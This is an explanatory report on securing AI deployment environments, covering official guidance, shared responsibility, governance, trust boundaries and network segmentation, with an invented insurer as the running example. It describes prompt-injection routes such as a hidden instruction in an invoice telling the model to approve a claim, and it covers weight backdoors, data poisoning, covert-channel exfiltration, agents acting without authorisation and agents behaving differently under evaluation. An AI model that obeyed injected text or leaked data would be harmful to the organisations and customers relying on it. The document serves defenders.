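# Securing the IT environment in which AI models are deployed

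## What an AI deployment environment contains and what can be attacked

An AI deployment environment is the set of hosts, networks, accounts, data stores and procedures in which an AI system runs. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, notes that organisations typically put AI systems inside IT infrastructure they already have. A company installs a model on servers it already manages, connects it to existing staff accounts and gives it access to folders that people have been filling for many years. The AI system inherits any weaknesses in this infrastructure, such as unpatched servers or folders that everyone can open. It also gives outsiders new routes into the company, because it reads text from many sources and can act on it.

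The core of such a system is a model, currently usually a large language model. This is a neural network that takes in text and generates text in reply. Its weights store what it learned in training as a very long list of numbers in ordinary files, and anyone who can read the files can copy them. The inference server is the program that loads the weights and answers requests. *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, also includes the front end that users see, the databases, the logging and any plugins in the AI system. Each part that other programs can address separately is an AI component and a possible target.

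A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an agent as usually consisting of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that gives the model its tools. US federal documents since October 2026 say "super intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order that September told agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence", though the legal definition of AI did not change (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

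An insurer with 2,000 staff can serve as an example of an ordinary setup, though the company and its figures are invented. The insurer obtained a model with 70 billion weights from an outside developer and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own past claims. The model runs in a private cluster, a group of machines that serves only the insurer, alongside an index of 400,000 internal documents and a tool that can update claims. The cluster has 12 services in all. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

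Security specialists classify the harm an attacker can do by three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that nobody changes the information, or the way the system behaves, without permission. Availability means that the system works when people need it. The US statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST quotes, uses the same three properties. It covers any event that, without legal authority, puts one of them at risk in a computer system or the data it holds. It also covers violations of the law or of the organisation's security policies.

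Integrity covers more for a model than for a database. In a NIST presentation on attacks against machine learning, Vassilev defines an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output. By that definition, an attacker can violate the system's integrity without changing any files, by sending input that makes the model answer wrongly.

### One request through the system

A claims handler at the insurer asks the system to check whether a garage's invoice matches the approved repair estimate and, if it does, to mark the claim ready for payment.

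The request starts in a browser on the handler's laptop. It names a customer and a claim, so it is already useful to an attacker who can read it. The handler's login is more useful, because an attacker who has it can ask anything the handler could ask, and every later component will treat those questions as the handler's. An attacker can also change the request before it leaves the laptop, or lock the account, though locking it stops only one person's work.

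The next component is the gateway, the program that receives every request, checks who sent it and passes it on. Many gateways also filter incoming and outgoing text, which ANSSI recommends treating as one more layer of defence against malicious requests. Whoever controls the gateway can read or rewrite the questions and answers of all 2,000 staff, or switch the filters off. Since all traffic passes through the gateway, flooding it with junk requests stops the service for everybody.

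The gateway passes the text to the inference server. The model's input does not yet contain the invoice or the estimate, so its first output is a request for a document search, which the scaffolding runs. An attacker could steal the model's weights from this server. NSA calls the weights a particularly critical component because they embody the computing power, collected data and technical work that went into training. The insurer did not pay for most of that training, but its copy was also trained on its customers' claims, some of which may be recoverable. ANSSI lists recovering training data among the aims of people who send models hostile queries, and adds that an attacker who knows the weights can get better at other attacks. Someone who can write to the weights file can also swap in a version with a backdoor, which behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears in its input. An attacker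 may be able to stop the server just by sending it awkward requests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six agencies from five countries issued in May 2026, describes "sponge attacks", inputs designed to use up computing power, memory or calls to other services.

The document index now runs the search. For each passage, it stores a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the passage is about, so that software can find text close in meaning to a query. The search returns the estimate and the invoice, and the scaffolding adds both to the model's input. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. (In ANSSI's example architecture, the search happens before the query reaches the model, but the risks are much the same.) An index built from 400,000 documents contains text copied from folders that each had their own access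 rules. A file that only the legal department can open in its original folder becomes readable to anyone who can use the chat, unless the index applies the same rule. ANSSI therefore says the system's answers must respect the access rights of the person asking.

The index is also the easiest way in for prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose the garage's invoice contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to approve the claim whatever the estimate says. The model receives the handler's question, the estimate and the invoice as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to read. An attacker can therefore target the model by posting an invoice, without logging in to anything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar case in which instructions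 in a phishing email cause an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware.

An attacker can disable the index by deleting or corrupting it. This may be worse than an outage, because the model will often keep answering without the documents and the handler may not notice.

If the model's next output is an instruction to mark the claim ready, the scaffolding calls the claims tool, which writes to the claims database. Attacks on the earlier stages could cause a leak or a wrong sentence, but an attack at this stage can cause a wrong payment. An attacker who takes over the tool can read any claims it can read, change them, or overwrite so many that the claims department has to stop work. Tools also return text to the model, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that this text can contain arbitrary instructions, so a compromised tool can also be used for prompt injection. The attack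 can then spread beyond the system, as in one of ANSSI's scenarios, where an attacker who controls a plugin puts malicious code into an email that the AI system generates, to attack whoever opens it.

Last, the components record what happened in a log. A full log holds the question, the retrieved passages, the answer and the tool call, so it duplicates much of the system's sensitive material, and it is easy to forget when deciding who may read what. An attacker who can edit the log can remove their own traces. ANSSI adds traceability to the usual three security properties. This means roughly that the organisation can account for what people and programs did on the system and investigate afterwards. If logging stops, the rest of the system may well keep running, but nobody will be able to tell later what it did.

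Following a request shows only a system already in service. Three of the six attack paths ANSSI draws begin earlier. In these, the attacker poisons the training data, inserts a backdoor through the development environment, or takes over an outside testing service that the organisation uses before launch. The insurer is open to the first two because it did its own fine-tuning, and it also depends on what the original developer did or failed to do. ANSSI calls this kind of tampering infection. Its other two categories, manipulation (hijacking the system's behaviour with malicious queries) and exfiltration (stealing information about or from the system), concern systems in use.

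A threat model records who might attack the system, what they want, and which routes they could take. One entry for the insurer might describe a dishonest garage that wants payment for repairs it never made, with a route that runs from an invoice through the index and the model to the claims tool. The entry is useful because it names components that someone can inspect.

Some harm can occur without an attacker. NIST has a separate category, the "SI control incident", for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, such as an unauthorised financial transaction. NIST excludes prompt injection because the agent did have instructions, though from the wrong person. A claim paid in error would look the same in the insurer's accounts in either case, but the insurer would have a different problem to fix.

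### Who controls what in three arrangements

How much of the deployment environment an organisation can protect itself depends on where the model runs. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, divides an AI system into five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model) and sets out who is responsible for each under different kinds of hosting.

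In the first arrangement, the organisation uses a model through a supplier's interface, sending text to the supplier's machines and receiving text back. The service may be a finished application, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. For these, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for governing its own data, configuring the product and training its users, and the supplier responsible for nearly everything else. The service may also be a managed platform, such as AWS Bedrock, on which the customer designs and secures its own application around a model that the supplier runs.

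In the second, the organisation rents computing capacity in a private cloud and installs the model there itself. CoSAI's nearest category is infrastructure as a service, which it describes as giving the customer "maximum control and responsibility across all layers". The cloud provider still runs the buildings and the physical machines.

In the third, the model runs on the organisation's own machines, so there is no provider to share responsibility for security and compliance. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training page for cloud customers, puts the organisation's share at 100 percent.

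| Layer | Supplier's interface | Private cloud | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for use, staff training | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |
| Documents and questions | Organisation chooses what to send; supplier handles what arrives | Organisation | Organisation |
| Application, index and tools | Supplier in a finished product; organisation if it builds its own | Organisation | Organisation |
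| Inference server and its operating system | Supplier | Organisation | Organisation |
| Storage of the weights | Supplier | Organisation | Organisation |
| Hardware and buildings | Supplier | Cloud provider | Organisation |
| Original training of the model | Supplier or another developer | Outside developer | Outside developer |

The bottom row is easy to misread because an organisation that downloads a model has complete control over the file but none over how the developer trained it. Running the model in-house does not remove a backdoor that was already in it when it was downloaded.

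The insurer runs its cluster in a private cloud, so the second column shows what it controls. If it had used a supplier's interface instead, theft of the weights would have been mainly the supplier's problem, but every question would have sent customers' names and claim details to someone else's servers. The attack through the garage's invoice works in all three arrangements, provided that the insurer connects its own documents and claims tool. Changing the host therefore shifts who bears the risks to the server and the weights, but leaves the risks from documents and tools roughly the same.

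### The April 2024 guidance

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is the most direct official guidance on the second and third arrangements. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, set up in September 2023, published it on 15 April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It was the Center's first release. NSA (2024) said the document was for owners of national security systems and for defence companies, but that anyone bringing AI into a managed environment could apply it. CISA's same-day alert, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, lists three aims: to improve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, to ensure that known vulnerabilities have suitable mitigations, and to provide ways to protect against, detect and respond to malicious activity.

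The eleven-page document has three main parts. The first, on securing the deployment environment, covers what should be in place before the AI system is installed: governance, architecture (including zero trust, the principle that no request is trusted because of where it comes from), hardened configurations and network protection. The second, on continuously protecting the AI system itself, covers checking models before and during use, securing the interfaces programs use to reach them, monitoring their behavior and protecting their weights. The third, on operation and maintenance, covers access controls, staff training, outside audits, updates, backups and deletion.

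The guidance is narrower in scope than its title suggests. It is for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems someone else developed, on their own premises or in a private cloud, and it applies most where both the threat and the value are high. The agencies state that it does not apply to organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. It therefore covers the insurer, but not a firm whose staff only use a finished chat product. A firm that builds its own index and tools around a supplier's model falls between these cases, and the guidance has no rule for it. The sensible reading is that the advice still applies to the components that firm runs.

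The guidance is also dated in places. It mentions prompt injection only once, as an example of malicious input, and doesn't mention agents. The agencies have since added to it without withdrawing it, and the May 2026 guidance on agents still lists it as a resource. The later guidance also keeps its premise. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors write that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" and that organisations should handle their security within existing frameworks.

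## Who owns the risk and what must be settled before integration

Governance determines who makes decisions and who is accountable for the results. For an AI system, this includes who may approve the installation, who may accept the remaining risk, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Governance is easily confused with compliance and technical control. If the insurer wants a person to approve every claim above a set amount, governance is choosing that amount and who may change it. The code in the claims tool that blocks those claims until a person approves them is a technical control. Showing an auditor that the rule exists and works is compliance. A company can have the code without assigning an owner to the rule, and then nobody knows who may raise the limit when the claims department complains about delays. It can also pass an audit because it has a written rule, even if no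 code enforces it.

Ownership of the risk from agents needs to be settled early because their errors can be hard to trace. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes several agents, each with a narrow task, working together on a payment that turns out to be wrong. The logs are fragmented, and nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error. If the insurer waits for such a payment before deciding who is responsible, the evidence may not show who is. The Centre therefore tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in policy.

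Most organisations can already record this in a risk register, a list of known risks, usually with an owner and a planned response for each. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, recommends using technology risk registers to inform the risk profile of the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders can oversee those risks and fund the responses.

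### What the April 2024 guidance asks for

Most of the governance requests from NSA and its partners are a sentence or two long. The agencies do not specify what proof would satisfy them, but it is fairly clear what a useful record would contain.

"Deploying AI Systems Securely" recommends that the person accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity also be accountable for the AI system's security. Otherwise the head of data science may assume that the security team is monitoring the cluster, while the security team regards it as a research project. A signed job description that lists the AI system would be good evidence of this accountability, particularly if it also lets that person stop a launch. A security chief who knows little about models can delegate the technical work and remain accountable for the result.

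A team outside IT that deploys or operates an AI system should work with the IT department to identify the environment and confirm that it meets the organisation's standards. This prevents a common problem where a project team sets up its own machines and administrator accounts and nobody adds them to the patching schedule. IT should document the check in a dated confirmation that lists the hosts, the version of the standard it checked them against, and any exceptions. Without the list of hosts, the confirmation is of little use because nobody can later tell whether it covered a machine that failed.

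Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to carry in a given area. The agencies ask that the AI system and its use fit both the organisation's overall tolerance and the tolerance set for the environment that hosts the system. The insurer might accept that a document assistant sometimes leaks a draft letter. If the same assistant is installed on machines that also run payroll, a flaw in it could do much more harm, although the assistant has not changed. The agencies want the threats, the potential impacts and the risk acceptance in writing. Risk acceptance is a decision to go ahead knowing what could still go wrong, so the record needs the name of someone with the authority to make that decision and should also include a review date.

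The developer's threat model is harder to get. NSA and its partners tell organisations to require one from the system's primary developer and to use it when choosing protections. A deploying company can inspect its own network, but without the threat model it has to guess how the developer collected training data and which attacks the developer tested. Good evidence would be a threat model for the installed version of the model, with the deploying team's written response to each threat in it.

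Many organisations will never have asked a model's developer for a threat model. NIST (2026) lists threat modelling by the developer among its proposed controls for predictive AI but does not include it in its moderate baseline, the set of controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm. A company can therefore implement the whole baseline without it. A company that downloads free weights under a standard licence usually cannot require the developer to supply a threat model. The best it can do is write its own from the published documentation and record the gaps as risks that somebody has accepted. The insurer has to write part of the threat model itself in any case, because no outside developer can describe threats to the insurer's own index, claims tool or fine-tuning data.

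Contracts make these demands enforceable. The agencies advise considering the security requirements of the deployment environment when drafting contracts for AI products and services. For data bought from third parties, they point to CISA's goals on reporting incidents and disclosing vulnerabilities. Without such terms, an organisation may find out after an attack that the supplier had no duty to report it, supply a fix or hand over logs. The signed clauses are the evidence that these duties exist, since an email from a salesperson will probably not bind anyone. Raising a concern is also not enough. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) with the Home Office, one interviewee pointed out that a new customer-records system did not support multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity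 at login), but the company adopted it anyway. A written requirement, with a named person who had to sign any exception, would at least have made someone explicitly accept the risk.

Last, the agencies ask for every stakeholder's roles and responsibilities, and for how each is held accountable. They consider this especially important where one group runs the IT environment and another runs the AI system. With that split, a night-shift engineer may notice the claims tool approving hundreds of payments and not know whether they are allowed to disconnect it. A one-page list of names, deputies and powers would prevent this if it covered nights and holidays. The guidance also asks for a culture in which data scientists, infrastructure staff and security staff can raise concerns. A log of concerns and the answers people gave would be a reasonable sign of that culture, though it would not prove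 that the culture exists.

### Prerequisites for agents

The May 2026 guidance on agents ends with Appendix A, which lists cybersecurity prerequisites to put in place before implementing agents. It has ten items under "Design" and eight under "Development".

Four of the design items concern permissions: assign the minimum access for each role, limit it to exact resources, operations and times, replace long-lived passwords and keys with ones that expire when the job ends, and withdraw any extra rights as soon as a sub-task finishes. The others ask for:

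- strong authentication
- an established framework such as zero trust
- a sandboxed environment (one sealed off from other systems) with encryption, limits on request rates and cleaning of inputs
- secure protocols and safe defaults
- checks that messages between components are intact and recent
- enough transparency in the architecture to detect signs of deception

Only the last of these would look strange on a checklist for ordinary software.

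The development items include secure coding practices, supply chain checks, threat modelling, a small application scope with monitoring for unusual behaviour, the organisation's existing governance policies, and regularly tested incident response plans. Under another item, organisations should include only components that "the owner fully understands and accepts the risks of", including external effects and any processes a component may trigger. Read strictly, this would rule out every agent, because nobody fully understands a large language model and the same guidance describes agents' decisions as opaque. A workable reading is that the owner must know everything the agent can reach and trigger, which people can list and check.

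The guidance also advises that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Many organisations already use agents for more than this. The guidance reports that agents support mission-critical capabilities in critical infrastructure and defence. IBM (2026) found that more than half of the organisations in its study of data breaches used agents to detect and contain threats. Containing a threat can mean locking accounts or cutting machines off the network, which is not low-risk. For the insurer, limiting agents to non-sensitive tasks would rule out almost every use, because a claim file is full of personal data.

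OCC (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for US bank examiners, expects that banks will use agents in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It suggests stricter controls where failure could have more serious consequences, with the least autonomy and most human oversight for the most serious uses. Technical sophistication matters less. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Banks do not need a separate risk appetite for AI, because the OCC treats AI as something that changes existing risks, such as operational and credit risk.

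There are still good arguments for caution. Scaling controls to consequences works only if the organisation has the controls, and the survey figures on AI access controls suggest that most do not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors also point out that methods for evaluating agents are immature and that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. They add that, for a repetitive task, an organisation can consider reducing the process or dropping it altogether.

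The guidance is also less strict in its details than in its headline. It recommends giving agents access and autonomy in phases, and requires human approval before an agent carries out a high-impact action. Neither would be needed if agents did only trivial work. The low-risk rule is unworkable as a flat ban for an insurer or a bank, and probably for most companies that have started using agents, but it works as a default. The insurer could let its agent compare invoices with estimates, and require a claims handler to confirm each change to a claim. Even the comparison uses sensitive data, so the insurer would be departing from the advice. It should record this departure in its risk register, with the name of the person who accepted the risk, the actions the acceptance covers, and an expiry date.

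### Frameworks and standards to govern by

An organisation can take some of its requirements from the four instruments that deal specifically with the cybersecurity of AI systems. Some of these instruments are much closer to completion than others.

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, modifying them and filling in values. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the home page of NIST's overlay project for AI, lists five use cases: generative AI such as a language-model assistant, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and controls for AI developers. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, changing its short name from COSAiS to COSIS. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that organisations using SP 800-53 already have people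 and procedures for planning and assessing controls, so they can extend these to AI instead of building a second system.

The overlays are still at an early stage. At the October renaming, the newest draft on the project page was an annotated outline from January 2026 that covers only predictive AI. Its two scenarios are forecasting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants, and it contains nothing written for the insurer's language model or its agent. NIST planned a full public draft of that volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, and a final series in 2027 if resources allow. The outline still shows how much the ordinary baseline leaves out. Six of the eleven controls it works through as examples are not in the moderate baseline, including one on preventing data theft through the system's boundary.

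*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) works at a higher level, applying NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework sorts security work into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). The profile has three focus areas. "Secure" covers what happens when an organisation integrates an AI system into its environment, as Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains, and the other two cover attackers and defenders who use AI. NIST issued a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. It had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but its project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments"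 and lists no later draft.

Britain and the European standards body ETSI have made more progress. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) in January 2025 as a voluntary code, which it aimed to turn into a global standard through ETSI. The result was ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. It has 13 principles in five phases, from design to end of life, and marks which stakeholders are mainly responsible for each. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Adoption makes it a national standard but not law, so a company has to follow it only if a contract or a regulation requires it.

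| Instrument | Voluntary? | How finished |
|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays | Yes; NIST invites organisations to borrow as many or as few suggestions as apply | Outline for predictive AI only |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Yes; it suggests priorities | Preliminary draft |
| UK code of practice | Yes | Published; the government has said it will update the code to mirror the ETSI standard |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, unless a contract or law requires it | Final, with a companion document on assessing conformance |

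The ETSI standard is the most useful of these for an organisation that has to sign a contract now, because a buyer can write it into the terms and an assessor can use the companion document to check the supplier. The standard also helps clarify roles. The National Law Review's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* reports that the British code defines a developer as any business or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. The insurer fine-tuned its model, so under that definition it is a developer as well as the system's operator, and it cannot refer every question about the model to the company that trained it. The insurer can keep whatever security framework it already follows for the underlying hosts.

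### How many organisations have policies and access controls

The DSIT survey is the best recent source on how common AI security practices are in Britain. Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. It used random probability sampling intended to represent businesses of all sizes, according to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*. In the survey, 31 per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24 per cent had security practices to manage AI's risks, 38 per cent planned to introduce them within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans to.

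The figure is low partly because some of that group had not started using AI, but this cannot fully explain it. Businesses already using AI tools made up 21 per cent of the full sample. Even if every business with security practices were a current user, only about a third of current users would have any. Accountability for cybersecurity in general is also patchy, with 31 per cent of all businesses and 68 per cent of large ones having a board member responsible for it.

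The survey did not break AI security down into particular controls. For that, the main source is IBM's annual report on data breaches, which covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM sponsored, analysed and published it. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) goes through the figures in detail:

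| Measure, 2026 | Share of breached organisations |
|---|---|
| Access controls on AI models and data | 40% |
| AI governance policy in place | 32% |
| Policy still in development | 33% |
| No policy | 35% |
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 38% (45% a year earlier) |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 29% (34% a year earlier) |
| Governance and security teams coordinate | 19% |

Of the organisations that had an AI-related breach, 92 per cent lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. This figure is consistent with missing controls leading to breaches but cannot establish it, because organisations that neglect access controls probably neglect other things too.

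These numbers should not be generalised beyond the 602 organisations, because all of them had suffered a breach and the researchers did not draw a random sample. The answers are also self-reported. As ComplexDiscovery notes, the researchers thought their sample leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes, and IBM sells the kind of products the findings favour. The sample changes each year, so the fall in the share of organisations with approval processes, from 45 to 38 per cent, does not mean that particular companies dropped them. Still, in both surveys, which had different sponsors and methods, only a minority of organisations had the basics in place.

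### An agent inside software the company already licenses

All six requests in the April 2024 guidance depend on somebody noticing when an AI system arrives. Suppose the insurer has used the same customer-service software for years, and the supplier adds an agent that reads incoming email, looks up the customer's record and sends a reply. A manager in motor claims notices the new option in the settings and turns it on. The insurer has bought nothing, so purchasing sees no order and IT has no new software to review.

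The supplier deployed the agent, so the case falls outside the guidance's scope. The requests also fail in practice. Nobody has told the person accountable for security at the insurer about the agent. The contract predates the agent and probably does not mention one. The insurer has no threat model and little leverage to get one until the contract comes up for renewal. The manager has in effect accepted a risk for the whole company, including the risk of prompt injection through a stranger's email. A department head can reasonably answer for slow or clumsy replies to customers, but not for access to records that other departments depend on.

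The usual methods for finding unapproved AI also work badly. Security people call tools that staff run without the organisation's approval "shadow AI", and 43 per cent of the breached organisations in IBM's study reported security incidents involving it, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. ComplexDiscovery recommends looking for it in network traffic, browser data, login records and expense claims. Those methods can find an analyst pasting customer records into an outside chatbot. But in the insurer's case, the traffic may go to the same supplier as before, staff log in to the same product, and there is no expense claim if the agent comes with the existing licence. A list of approved products would also show the software as approved.

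A program can now read customers' messages and write to them without a person in between. Such a change in access should trigger the review, whether or not the company buys anything. To make sure it does, the insurer can restrict the settings that enable agents to a few administrators, who may turn an agent on only after the accountable person has agreed. It can also keep an AI inventory with a separate entry for each AI function within a product, recording its owner, the data it reads, the actions it can take, who enabled it and when. A named person then has to compare the inventory with the actual settings periodically and read the supplier's release notes.

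Once the agent has an entry, most of the April requests apply after all. IT can confirm which systems the agent touches, the accountable person can accept or refuse the risk, and the insurer can record in the roles list who switches the agent off. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance covers organisations that operate agents from a vendor, so Appendix A can serve as the checklist. If the product offers only "on" and "off", with no way to limit which records the agent reads, it cannot meet the least-privilege items, and the sensible decision is usually to leave the agent off until the product can meet them.

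None of this helps if the supplier turns the agent on for every customer by default, because then nobody at the insurer makes a decision. Only a contract clause can deal with that, by requiring the supplier to give notice of new AI functions and keep them off until the insurer enables them. An insurer without such a clause has to rely on spotting the change in the settings, perhaps weeks after the agent has started answering its customers.

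## Security boundaries between the AI system and the rest of the network

NSA and its partners want an organisation to identify the security boundaries in its IT environment before deploying an AI system, and to work out how the system fits within them. They do not define "security boundary", so this section uses the definition in *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, which sets out the kinds of Windows flaws Microsoft intends to fix. It describes a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of areas with different levels of trust. In practice, some program must check whatever crosses the boundary.

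Microsoft lists ten security boundaries in Windows. One is the network, and others separate two users, two programs, or a website and the rest of the computer. A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks connections according to rules. It can enforce a boundary but is not itself one. It enforces nothing if it allows every connection, and some boundaries, such as the one between two users of one computer, don't need a firewall. A boundary can also lie inside an organisation, such as the one at the insurer between the legal department's files and everyone else's.

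Threat modellers often say "trust boundary" instead of "security boundary", and some dislike Microsoft's narrower usage. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* argues against the idea that a boundary exists only when a company commits to defending it. For a buyer, though, the commitment is the useful part. Microsoft counts a Windows component as a boundary only if it has explicitly named it as one. It excludes the line between an administrator and the core of the operating system, because an administrator can turn the protections off. An organisation that relies on a supplier's product to keep two things apart should ask whether the supplier would treat a failure of that separation as a vulnerability and fix it.

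NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Because this includes points where data can leave, a chat window that loads pictures from the internet is part of the attack surface even if nobody can log in through it.

The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after taking over one component. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts identities and downstream services as part of it, along with machines and data. An organisation can shrink the attack surface without shrinking the blast radius. If the insurer takes its gateway off the public internet, fewer people can attack it, but anyone who does get in can reach as much as before.

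### Drawing the data flows

People usually find boundaries by drawing the system. The method needs a whiteboard and someone from each team that runs a part of it:

1. Draw a box for each component and each outside party, and an arrow for each flow of data. Include the flows that people forget, such as the nightly copy of folders into the index.
2. Beside each box, write down who can change what is in it.
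3. Draw a dashed line across every arrow where that answer changes.
4. For each dashed line, write down what a program checks there, which program does it, and what happens when the check fails.

The garage's invoice shows why the second step matters. The garage emails the invoice to the insurer, a clerk saves it to a claims folder, the importer copies it into the index, and the scaffolding puts it into the model's input. The mail server checks the attachment for malware, but no later step checks it. By the time the invoice reaches the model, it looks like an internal document, even though someone outside the insurer wrote it. The index's box on the whiteboard should therefore be labelled "anyone who can send us an invoice".

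The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends security controls at every point where information enters or leaves an agent system, such as tool calls and data preparation. Drawing the system is the practical way to find those points. The points where the team writes "nothing" in the fourth step are the ones to fix first.

### Five crossings peculiar to AI

| Crossing | What changes there | What a program can check |
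|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents enter the model's input | A stranger's text joins the user's request | Who wrote the text; whether this user may read it |
| Model output enters another program | Text may become a link, a web page or code | Format, links, permitted commands |
| The model calls a tool | Text becomes an action | Amounts, record numbers, human approval |
| Training data enters the weights | Text changes how the model behaves later | Source and date of each record |
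| Traffic leaves for outside services | The organisation loses control of the data | Destination, volume, type of content |

Retrieved text is the hardest to check. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) explains that an instruction in a plain text file can be enough for an attack, and that images and audio may carry instructions too. Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. Its Spotlighting technique is probabilistic: it puts random delimiters around outside text, inserts a symbol between the words, or encodes the whole passage, and the application tells the model not to obey any instructions in it. A classifier that looks for known attacks is also probabilistic. Microsoft (2026) added a check of this kind to its email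 security product in July 2026, with automatic quarantine for high-confidence threats.

These filters are worth having, but a check that an attacker can get past by rewording an email is not a security boundary. The organisation also needs a fixed rule somewhere further along the route.

A security boundary can be placed at the model's output. Any program that receives the output should treat it as untrusted, since an outsider may have influenced it. For example, a browser displaying an answer may load an image from a URL in the answer, and the URL can contain data that the request then sends to an outside server. The chat page can block all external content, regardless of what the model writes.

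Tool calls can be checked against fixed rules as well. The insurer's claims tool can look up the approved estimate and refuse any larger payment, so it should not rely on the model to confirm that an invoice matches the estimate. The tool's reply goes back into the model's input, so the scaffolding has to treat the reply as retrieved text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends an allow list of approved tools and versions.

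Training data crosses the security boundary long before anyone sees its effect on the model. The insurer fine-tuned its model on past claims, in which customers and garages had written much of the text. NSA and its partners recommend keeping a catalogue of trusted data sources and examining the developer's list of sources where one is available. Knowing a record's source from the catalogue does not establish that its contents are true.

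Outgoing traffic is difficult to close off completely. Besides links, images and tool calls, Microsoft describes covert channels, in which an outsider can observe some side effect of a tool. A manipulated model can then leak a single bit by calling or not calling the tool. An allow list will not stop every such channel, though leaking a claim file one bit at a time would be slow.

### Segmentation and the 132 connections

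Segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them. On a flat network, which has no such divisions, any machine can try to connect to any other. Each of the insurer's 12 services could contact the 11 others, which makes 12 × 11 = 132 possible directed connections. (The gateway contacting the index and the index contacting the gateway count as two.) The application needs perhaps 14 of them:

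| Service | What it needs to contact | Direct connections | Services reachable in any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Gateway | 1 | 9 |
| Gateway | Login service, scaffolding, log | 3 | 8 |
| Scaffolding | Inference server, index, claims tool, log | 4 | 6 |
| Inference server | Weights store, log | 2 | 2 |
| Claims tool | Claims database, log | 2 | 2 |
| Document importer | File store, index | 2 | 2 |
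| Login service, index, claims database, file store, weights store, log | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 29 |

On the flat network, an attacker who takes over the document importer can try stolen passwords on the claims database, look for an unpatched flaw in the log server, and go on through all 11 targets. With segmentation, the attacker can connect from the importer only to the file store and the index. Across the whole network, segmentation removes 118 of the 132 connections, or 89 per cent.

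The number of direct connections understates how far an attacker can get. The front end can contact only the gateway, but an attacker who controls the front end and then takes over the gateway can move on to the scaffolding, and from there to the claims tool and its database. By taking over one service after another, an attacker who starts at the front end can reach 9 of the other 11 services. Across the whole cluster, 29 pairs of services allow an attacker to get from the first to the second in this way, about twice the number of direct connections.

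At each step, the attacker must exploit another weakness or misuse a permitted request, which takes time and gives defenders a chance to notice. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026) warns that attackers now use AI agents to carry out intrusions faster and on a larger scale, which shortens that delay. It adds that the techniques and the targeted vulnerabilities have not changed, and it still recommends segmentation.

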